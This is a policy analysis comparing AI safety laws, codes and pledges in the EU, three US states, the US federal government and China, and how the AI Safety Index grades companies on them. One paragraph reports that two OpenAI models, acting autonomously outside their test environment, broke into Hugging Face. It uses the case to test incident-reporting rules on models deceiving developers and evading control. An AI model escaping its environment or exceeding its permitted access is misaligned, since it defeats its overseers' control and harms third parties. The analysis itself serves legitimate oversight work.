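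Raters will see only part of this. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral has signed the code but has not published a framework. It may still be complying fully, or it may not have written one.

### What a signature changes

Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider whose model falls under them, whether or not it signs the code. Signing affects only how a company shows that it complies. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance to the AI Office by other adequate means, and will probably have to explain more because it cannot rely on the code.

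*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, because it requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when setting them. The American administration accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign, which seems too strong, since Meta refused without breaking the law. But signing isn't purely altruistic either, because companies that don't sign must prove the same things to the same regulator with less help.

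Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, in August 2025. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, xAI.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others |
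| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly declined | Meta |
| Not on the list, with no known public position | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai |

xAI signed only the chapter on severe risks, so it must show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. For a rating of severe-risk management, its signature therefore counts as much as OpenAI's, and an indicator that gave xAI half marks would be penalising it over transparency and copyright.

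Some full signatures mean less than they seem to. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A company that neither has nor plans to train such a model can sign the chapter without taking on any extra work. The Chinese companies' absence is also hard to interpret. If they offer models above the threshold in the EU, they have the same duties as Meta, but they may be preparing to show compliance in their own way or not preparing at all.

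### How three American states made frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made safety frameworks compulsory. The legislature gave its reasons in the bill's text (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It found that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

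The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the European one, so the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need almost four months to reach it. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have duties for that model under the European rules but not under California's.

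Such a developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from using models inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The statute defines catastrophic risk more precisely than most company policies do, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

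The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. The Chinese Interim Measures have no equivalent.

New York and Illinois have since adopted laws very similar to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing one core template. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. A first violation can now cost $1 million (previously $10 million) and later ones $3 million (previously $30 million). Illinois followed on 6 July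 2026, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws of this kind.

| Law | Framework compulsory from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Compulsory outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | August 2025 for new models | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Outside testing under the code, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
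| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

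For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. The American fines are small by comparison, and each state's attorney general has to sue to collect them.

#### Shorter deadlines for fewer incidents

New York and Illinois set stricter deadlines for reporting incidents than California does, and stricter than the European code's for most kinds of harm. But all three state laws count the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

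Gao reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting autonomously and outside their test environment, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. If the break-in injured nobody and did no damage on a catastrophic scale, California would require a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the European code, the test would be whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, which is much easier to meet.

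The public will see few of these reports, because the freedom of information laws in all three states exempt both them and the summaries of risk from internal use. Raters will therefore face the problem of confidential filings in California and New York too. California is to publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

#### What remains voluntary inside the duty

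The state laws are stricter about whether a framework exists than about what it contains. A Californian developer must describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics, one of which is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a framework could cover that topic by explaining that the company seldom uses third parties. The California statute doesn't set a level at which a capability becomes dangerous, or require a company to stop development when a model reaches it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a little more, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad powers to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*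 (2026), and could use them to make the requirements more specific.

Whatever the company does write becomes binding, since failure to follow its own framework is a violation in all three states. It can still change the text, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Firm B, from the earlier example, were a large developer in California, it could drop its test, but it would have to say so and give a reason, and it could not skip the test while the old text was still in effect.

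The Illinois audit adds an outside check. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The published report will be the most useful document for raters that any of the three laws produces, because it is direct public evidence of compliance. It will be weaker evidence of quality. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the audits test companies against their own standards, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The centre adds that New York's legislature first passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after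 months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

Voluntary texts can also gain legal force through these laws. California may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative way to meet its incident-reporting duty. If a developer chooses to follow the guidance, failing to meet it violates Californian law, even though the guidance itself may bind nobody. A separate bill, introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would go further. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety provisions of the voluntary EU code.

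### Anthropic's two frameworks

No law required Anthropic to publish its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. On 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, the company published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

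Anthropic's new compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of this grew out of practices it had followed for years. It uses the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

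This division helps raters because it separates what the company accepts as a legal duty from what it merely promises. A rater can find what, if anything, the promises add to the legal duties only by comparing the two documents. A rating that gave points for each document would count their shared content twice.

The division also lets Anthropic make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without risking a fine of up to $1 million each time it misses one, provided that only the compliance framework counts as its "own framework" under SB 53. That may be good for safety, because a company that feared a fine for every promise would probably promise less. But it also makes the more ambitious document the less enforceable one. The voluntary policy may also count as a framework despite Anthropic's intentions, because the statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for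 managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the policy appears to fit that definition. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning these transparency practices as competition intensified. Half a year after the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and three other developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The law gives companies strong reason to announce and explain such changes, but it still allows them to make the changes openly.

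### Two federal arrangements between promise and duty

At the federal level, companies may have little choice about commitments that no statute imposes. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

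*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The argument is persuasive about incentives, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will not feel free to refuse a request for early access. But a licence normally comes with published criteria and a right of appeal, whereas The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

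Early access under this arrangement is hard for a rater to classify. It is not a legal duty in the ordinary sense, because no statute or regulation requires it and sets a penalty for refusing. But it also shows little about a company's willingness to act without pressure. Participation is weak evidence that a company's model is safe, because the government has not said what it tests or what counts as passing.

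The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to an ordinary pledge. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

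This promise has a date, so it is easier to check than most pledges. By January a rater will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. The auditor's duties are less clear, because the companies are supposed to hire one a month before the minimum standards are due. The Illinois statute specifies the auditor's independence, access to documents and public report, and a rater would want to know the same things about an auditor hired under the Accord.

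The Accord also commits Meta to outside scrutiny. Meta declined to sign the European code, which would have involved a different form of scrutiny. Under the Accord, all six companies would have auditors a year before Illinois begins to require audits. A company that publishes a thorough audit in 2027 will be doing more than any of the three state laws requires that year, but from January 2028 the same audit could be the minimum under Illinois law.

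## How do the Chinese industry's 2024 commitments compare with the Seoul commitments?

Chinese law has no test for severe risks, so a rater assessing how a Chinese developer handles them has to look at the company's voluntary commitments. The developer may have signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the Chinese commitments of December 2024, or both. The two texts share a lot of language, but the Chinese one omits the parts of the Seoul text that a rater can check most easily.

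### How the two texts came about

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, at the second of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists sixteen first signatories, including nine American companies and one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the people behind the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the other Chinese companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

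Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025): the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Every signatory's safety framework was due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February, so on a literal reading the newcomers had three days to publish theirs.

The Chinese commitments came from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Seventeen companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). New America's *Translation* of an earlier AIIA pledge describes the alliance as apparently "pseudo-official" and says a group of institutions led by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, launched it in October 2017. CAICT also drafted the 2024 text and issued it through the alliance, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*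 (2026), a report on AI safety governance.

The English list of signatories from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) uses registered company names, some of which are hard to recognise. A rater who searches it for "DeepSeek" will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the company never signed.

| Developer | Name in the English list | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
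| Z.ai | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | No | December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) | No | December 2024 |
| ByteDance | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology (its cloud business) | No | December 2024 |
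| Moonshot AI | Not listed | No | No |

Baidu, Huawei and Tencent also signed the Chinese text but not the Seoul one. By July 2025 five more companies had signed the Chinese text, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of AI models, so a rater can learn little about severe risks from the growth from 17 signatories to 22.

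### The texts side by side

The preamble of the Seoul text lists eight existing "best practices", which repeat almost word for word the pledges that the White House collected from American companies in 2023. Eight numbered paragraphs follow on how a company should manage severe risks. The Chinese text has six commitments, each a short paragraph. It covers AI in general, with some extra attention to large models, while the Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones.

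| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Chinese wording compared with Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By specialists, before each release or update | Weaker on severe risks and outside testers; stronger on updates |
| Risk thresholds | Levels at which severe risks would be intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines | Weaker |
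| Promise not to develop or deploy | Applies if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None | Absent |
| Published safety framework | Due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | No such document and no date | Absent |
| Responsibility inside the company | Assigned roles and enough resources | A designated safety leader and specialist teams | Equal |
| Security of model weights | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders | No specific mention | Absent |
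| Data and infrastructure security | General investment in cybersecurity | Encryption, access controls, checks for poisoned data, penetration tests, a plan for incidents | Stronger |
| Open-source measures | None specific to open source | "Appropriate" safety measures | Stronger, but undefined |
| Transparency to the public | Each model's abilities, limits and suitable uses; how the company carries out its commitments | Each model's abilities, limits, uses and risks; the company's safety measures | Equal |
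| Transparency to governments | Details too sensitive to publish go to home governments or other trusted bodies | Openness to "all stakeholders" | Weaker |
| Role of outsiders | Explain what part, if any, they play in assessing risks; encourage them to report flaws | General acceptance of oversight | Weaker |
| Labelling of AI output | Ways for users to recognise AI-made sound and images | None | Absent |
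| Research | Societal risks; better ways of assessing and reducing risk | Safety of new applications such as agents and robots, with published findings | Equal; stronger on publication |

Chinese law fills some of the gaps in the Chinese commitments. The clearest case is labelling, which is already a legal duty, so a rater who compared only the pledges would mark a Chinese company down for failing to promise something it must do anyway. The law also partly covers transparency to governments, because companies already give the regulator their test questions and results as part of the security assessment. But the Seoul wording would also cover results on severe risks, which the Chinese assessment doesn't require.

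The Chinese clauses on data and infrastructure are more detailed than anything comparable in the Seoul text. Signatories promise to detect poisoned training data (material planted to corrupt a model), encrypt operational data, run regular penetration tests and decide in advance who does what after a security incident. A rubric with a general security category could credit these useful promises. However, the data clause mainly protects trade secrets and users' privacy, while the Seoul text focuses on theft of the model's weights, which would put a dangerous model in someone else's hands.

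The testing commitments differ mainly in what companies test for. Seoul signatories promise to test for severe threats. The Chinese text prioritizes testing a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could therefore keep the Chinese commitment by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

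The closest term to "threshold" in the Chinese text is "baseline". The Chinese phrase translated as "realistic safety risk baselines" is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs". CAICT's 2026 report also uses "baseline" for the entry standard that a company sets when it designs a product. That standard is a minimum level of quality, whereas a Seoul threshold marks a maximum level of danger. A company could probably satisfy the Chinese clause by adopting the 90% pass rate from GB/T 45654-2025 as its baseline, and the commitments set no consequence for falling below it.

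CAICT knew how thresholds work and has recommended something close to them, but the companies have not promised to set them. Concordia AI reports that when CAICT asked signatories for details of what they were doing, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk. The 2026 report also advises developers to define how much frontier risk they will accept, with OpenAI's framework as the example.

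### Why thresholds and the published framework matter most for scoring

A threshold gives a rater something to compare a test result with. Suppose an outside laboratory finds that a new model gives beginners substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. If the developer has published a threshold for biological weapons, the rater can check whether the result crosses it and whether the promised safeguards were in place at release. If the developer has only a "realistic baseline", which it need not publish and which may not cover biology, the same result shows that the model is dangerous but not that the company broke a commitment. The Seoul text requires thresholds to be checkable: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

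The promise not to develop or deploy depends on the thresholds. Without them, a company can always maintain that a risk is manageable, because it never said what would make one unmanageable. This is probably why the Chinese text lacks both the promise and the thresholds. If only the promise were added to the existing Chinese wording, nothing would trigger it.

The published framework also matters in practice because it is the document raters read. Stelling and colleagues could rate only companies that had published one. A Chinese signatory could keep most of its promises by appointing a safety leader, testing every release, encrypting its data and describing its models in their documentation, yet produce nothing that such a rubric could score.

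The Seoul promise was easy to check because it had a deadline. Once the Paris summit ended on 11 February 2025, a rater could list which signatories had a framework and which did not. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) noted at the time that the Chinese pledge had no defined timeline. CAICT, the organiser, asked for details by 15 March 2025, but the companies had not committed to that date.

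The Seoul commitments are more precise than the Chinese text, which also makes them easier to break. Z.ai signed both and breached the Seoul commitments by not publishing a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't published one either, but they signed only the Chinese text and never promised to. A rubric that scored companies only on whether they kept their promises would therefore rank DeepSeek above Z.ai on this point, which seems perverse when neither has published a framework.

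The Seoul text is easier to check than the Chinese one, but it isn't necessarily strict. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether its safeguards keep the risk below them. The promise to halt applies only "in the extreme". Companies may also change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. A company with a very high threshold could comply fully and never have to hold back a model. But its threshold would be on record, so a rater could mark the company down for setting it too high.

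### Singer's reading, and what the ministry's backing adds

A month after the Chinese commitments appeared, Singer argued that the Seoul text had directly inspired them. He cited their similar promises and sometimes identical language, and a pattern in Chinese policy of launching a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

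The wording largely supports Singer. Seoul signatories promise to report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable domains of use, and Chinese signatories promise information about capabilities, "applicable fields" and limitations. Both texts end a list of promises with one to use AI to address the great problems facing the world or society. But nearly all of this overlap is with the Seoul preamble. The Chinese text has almost no counterpart to the numbered paragraphs on thresholds and halting, which were the new part of the Seoul text. Singer also says both sets of companies promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese text doesn't mention severe threats.

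Singer recognised that the Seoul text centres on red lines and that the Chinese text does not. He suggested that the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and that red lines could look too restrictive so soon after its crackdown on technology companies. CAICT's later report fits that explanation. It describes with approval a worldwide shift in focus from "macro" risks to safety problems that hold back the use of AI in industry. It also summarises the Seoul commitments in one line, as a promise by companies to complete specified tests before release, and does not mention the thresholds.

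Singer hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed within ten days of his article. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not, and in September 2025 CAICT still counted only 20 signatories, the original 16 plus the four that joined in February. The convergence he described has gone further among start-ups than among the developers of the most widely used Chinese models.

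In Singer's view, the industry ministry's support gives the Chinese commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. This is a good reason to expect more follow-up than a typical trade association would achieve. CAICT asked signatories about the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing, and by July 2025 eighteen companies had given some account of their practices. But official support can only reinforce what the companies have promised, and the Chinese text does not require them to set any threshold for biological weapons.

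#### How voluntary is a pledge with a ministry behind it?

The Chinese commitments are as voluntary as the Seoul ones in the sense that no company faces a penalty for breaking them. A Chinese company may still have found it awkward to refuse, because the ministry behind CAICT regulates telecoms and promotes the electronics and software industries, and most signatories have reason to want its goodwill. "Voluntary" hardly fits China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company, which are state-owned and were in effect making a promise to another part of the state.

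Signing also appears to have been voluntary. Moonshot AI, which Singer names among the Chinese developers pushing the frontier, is not among the first 17 signatories or the five that followed. It may have declined, or CAICT may not have asked, but evidently nobody made it sign. Signing does not help a company launch a product either, because officials examine filings using GB/T 45654-2025 rather than the pledge.

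Governments were also behind the Seoul commitments, and a company that wanted good relations with London or Seoul had reason to sign. The two pledges differ only in how much government pressure lay behind them, and both were much easier to decline than the American government's requests in 2026 for early access to new models. A rater can reasonably class both as voluntary commitments. AGORA's labels are misleading here because they list the Seoul text as "proposed" and the Chinese one as "enacted", although neither is law.

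Official backing makes the Chinese pledge more likely to have some effect, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of what the company would do on its own. The pledge also added less because Chinese developers of public chatbots were already required to test their models before launch, check their training data and secure their systems. The promises that clearly went further covered open-source releases, research into new risks, public disclosure of safety measures, and risk management during development, before the security assessment applies.

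The 2024 pledge could also become law. According to Singer, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens to the 2024 pledge, raters will have to reconsider how much credit it deserves.

### The July 2025 version and the dispute about DeepSeek

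A revised text appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, this time under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job is to represent China abroad and that it doesn't appear designed to test models itself. They found its exact relationship with the government unclear. At the conference, however, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the institutions had set it up with government support.

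CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) is the December 2024 pledge with two changes. Despite its title, it is not a safety framework in the sense raters use. The first five commitments are the same in substance. One of the changes is a new seventh commitment, which covers international exchanges on safety, public education about AI and efforts to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

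The changes to the sixth commitment matter more for severe risks. The 2024 version promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents and robots, the only phrase in the text that came close to addressing loss of control. The 2025 version drops that phrase and the mention of agents and robots. It instead promises closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevention of abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI judged that this put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but noted that the text never defines the risks. The revision therefore strengthened the pledge on misuse but weakened it on loss of control. Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance, warned at the same session about the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the organisers could have named those risks.

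The 2025 text still has no thresholds, no promise to halt and no deadline.

Observers disagree about whether DeepSeek stayed out of this version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", which would be a notable retreat for the best-known Chinese developer. The opposing view is that there was no second round to join, because the July document was the alliance's plan for future work and companies had not yet signed it. On this view, DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

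The documents support the opposing account on the main point. In the 2024 text, companies made the commitments and were listed by name. In the 2025 text, the commitments are launched by "members of" CnAISDA, which are research institutions and think tanks, and no companies are listed. CAICT's announcement said that it would work with the signatory companies to put the new version into practice through disclosure and testing, which suggests that it had the existing signatories in mind. CAICT's January 2026 report gives 22 signatories for the December 2024 commitments but no number for the July 2025 version. AI Frontiers doesn't list the companies that supposedly joined.

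The 2025 text reads as a pledge that its sponsors issued without collecting new company signatures. Its preamble adopts the commitments as a code of conduct, as the earlier one did, and the text contains no tasks or dates, so "work plan" isn't quite the right description. A rater should record DeepSeek as a signatory of the December 2024 commitments and should neither add nor subtract credit for July 2025, unless CAICT publishes a list of companies that have accepted the newer text.

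### What changed in 2026

CAICT reported 22 signatories in January 2026, the same number as in the previous July. In February, China Daily repeated an older figure when it described the International AI Safety Report 2026 as highlighting the commitments of 17 Chinese companies. CAICT also suggested in its report that the industry could use testing, including work with third parties, to verify companies' disclosures. This would help raters more than additional signatures would, but CAICT gave no timetable for it.

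The largest change for the Seoul signatories was in the law. SB 53 legally requires the large Californian developers among them to publish a framework, but their promise not to develop or deploy is still voluntary.

China's leaders have begun to talk about loss of control, a risk that the industry's text no longer mentions. DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference notes that Xi Jinping used the term there, in his first known mention of the risk specifically in connection with AI. Its contributors caution that he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by it. Companies seem to have been slower to take up the subject. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

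## How have published ratings treated legal duties and signed pledges?

The AI Safety Index has graded Chinese developers alongside Western ones in each of its last three editions, so its publisher has repeatedly had to decide how to treat legal duties. Because experts in all three editions graded whole domains (groups of related indicators) rather than individual indicators, neither a legal duty nor a signed pledge was worth a fixed number of points.

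### From a caveat to a summary of the law

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) covered seven companies and failed two, both Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Z.ai scored 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. The institute acknowledged that it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which it considered far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies relied less on self-governance because China already had regulations. It did not adjust the grades to account for this, so readers had to guess how much of each F came from poor safety and how much from the choice of indicators. The institute advised Z.ai to publish the framework the company had promised at Seoul.

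The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) was more generous, and its reviewers commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires. The institute cited binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, along with voluntary national standards on risk management, and concluded that Chinese companies had a stronger baseline of accountability than Western ones on some indicators. The index thus credited companies for operating under a rule, which is weaker evidence than a record of following it.

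The winter edition also added indicators for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice to its Information Sharing domain, which had included neither in the summer. It did not add the Chinese commitments, although Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all signed those a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute advised all three companies to consider signing the EU code.

For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, carried over from the previous edition. The summary sorts Chinese instruments into five levels, from national statutes to policy documents and leaders' speeches, and explains how each affects companies. Reviewers also received a map of the duties in the EU code and, for the first time, in the three American state laws. The institute stressed that the map was only context and set no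 grading thresholds. It said it was "not obvious" whether companies were more likely to keep voluntary commitments or to follow draft laws and standards not yet in force, and it left reviewers to draw their own conclusions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |

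DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in half a year and then fell by more than half. Chinese law did not loosen over that period, so it can't explain the fall. In Information Sharing, where the indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, DeepSeek dropped from C- to D-. The reviewers were looking at newer evidence. Two members had also left the panel and one had joined. We can't tell from the published grades how much each change mattered.

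### How a reviewer arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's staff collect public evidence and survey answers and arrange them by indicator and company on a grading sheet for each of the six domains. Each reviewer then reads the sheets for the domains they know about and gives every company one letter grade per domain. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. It converts the letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

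Reviewers have a written scale for each of these domains. In Safety Frameworks, for example, a B means a robust framework with minor gaps, and an F means no credible framework. But the scales for frameworks, risk assessment and current harms do not cover whether a law requires the practice, so reviewers must decide for themselves whether a legally required practice deserves full, partial or no credit.

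Suppose a company's main achievement in a domain is a practice required by law. One reviewer gives the company a C (2.0) because the practice is useful, while another gives it an F (0) because it had no choice. The published average is a D (1.0), which neither reviewer thinks is right. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many reviewers held each view, or whether a reviewer who discounted Chinese legal duties also discounted Californian ones.

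This discretion lets an expert recognize that a label on a synthetic video does nothing about biological weapons, which a mechanical count of duties would miss. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators themselves and keeping the grades consistent. But the discretion also means that a company can't look up in advance how much credit the index gives for legal duties.

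### Where the grading sheets count Chinese law

The Future of Life Institute makes some of the decisions before its reviewers start, through what it enters for each company. Under watermarking, it gives a legal duty the same credit as a working product. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba share a single entry, "Yes", because a national standard requires labels on AI-generated content. The institute adds that the government has acted against companies that don't comply, but it gives no evidence about these three companies' labels. Google also has a "Yes", for SynthID, a working system that marks text and images. OpenAI has a "No" for text because it has developed a method but hasn't adopted it.

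The entries on incident reporting are less consistent. Those for the three Chinese companies list only the duties in the Interim Measures and the deep synthesis rules, with a note that these are not directly tied to catastrophic events. OpenAI's entry under government notification is "No policy", because the company said in the survey that no written rule obliged it to notify an outside body. By then, however, California's SB 53 had required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents for five months. The institute printed that duty above the company entries, as background. Mistral's entry is "No information found", even though it has signed the EU code, which also covers incident reporting.

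A reviewer who skipped the background would conclude that DeepSeek had a duty to report incidents and OpenAI had none. The index therefore favors Chinese companies over American and European ones on this indicator, because it presents only Chinese law as if it were the company's own practice.

Reviewers could compare the law with companies' practice on privacy, which they could not do for watermarking or incident reporting. The sheet's introduction describes Chinese law as ensuring robust protection, while the company entries record what the companies do. All three train their models on users' inputs by default, and Alibaba offers no way to opt out. A Chinese cybersecurity centre found that Z.ai's Qingyan chatbot had collected more information than users had authorised.

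The summary of Chinese law also differs slightly between domains. Reviewers of risk assessment read that no Chinese standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly addresses severe risks from advanced AI. Reviewers of safety frameworks read about a recommended standard on risk management whose appendix lists loss of control and the misuse of science for weapons. The Future of Life Institute offers no evidence that any of the three companies follows that standard. Still, reviewers who graded only the first domain would have a different idea of how far Chinese standards go than those who graded only the second.

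Benchmarks avoid the problem because they measure how a model behaves, whatever the reason. Alibaba's model scored highest (0.98 out of 1) on HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford University covering violence, fraud and similar harms. Z.ai's model scored highest (0.94) on AIR-Bench, which its designers built from government regulations and company policies. The Chinese security assessment may have helped, since it requires companies to test for many of the same harms, but DeepSeek works under the same rules and scored only 0.80 on HELM Safety and 0.78 on AIR-Bench.

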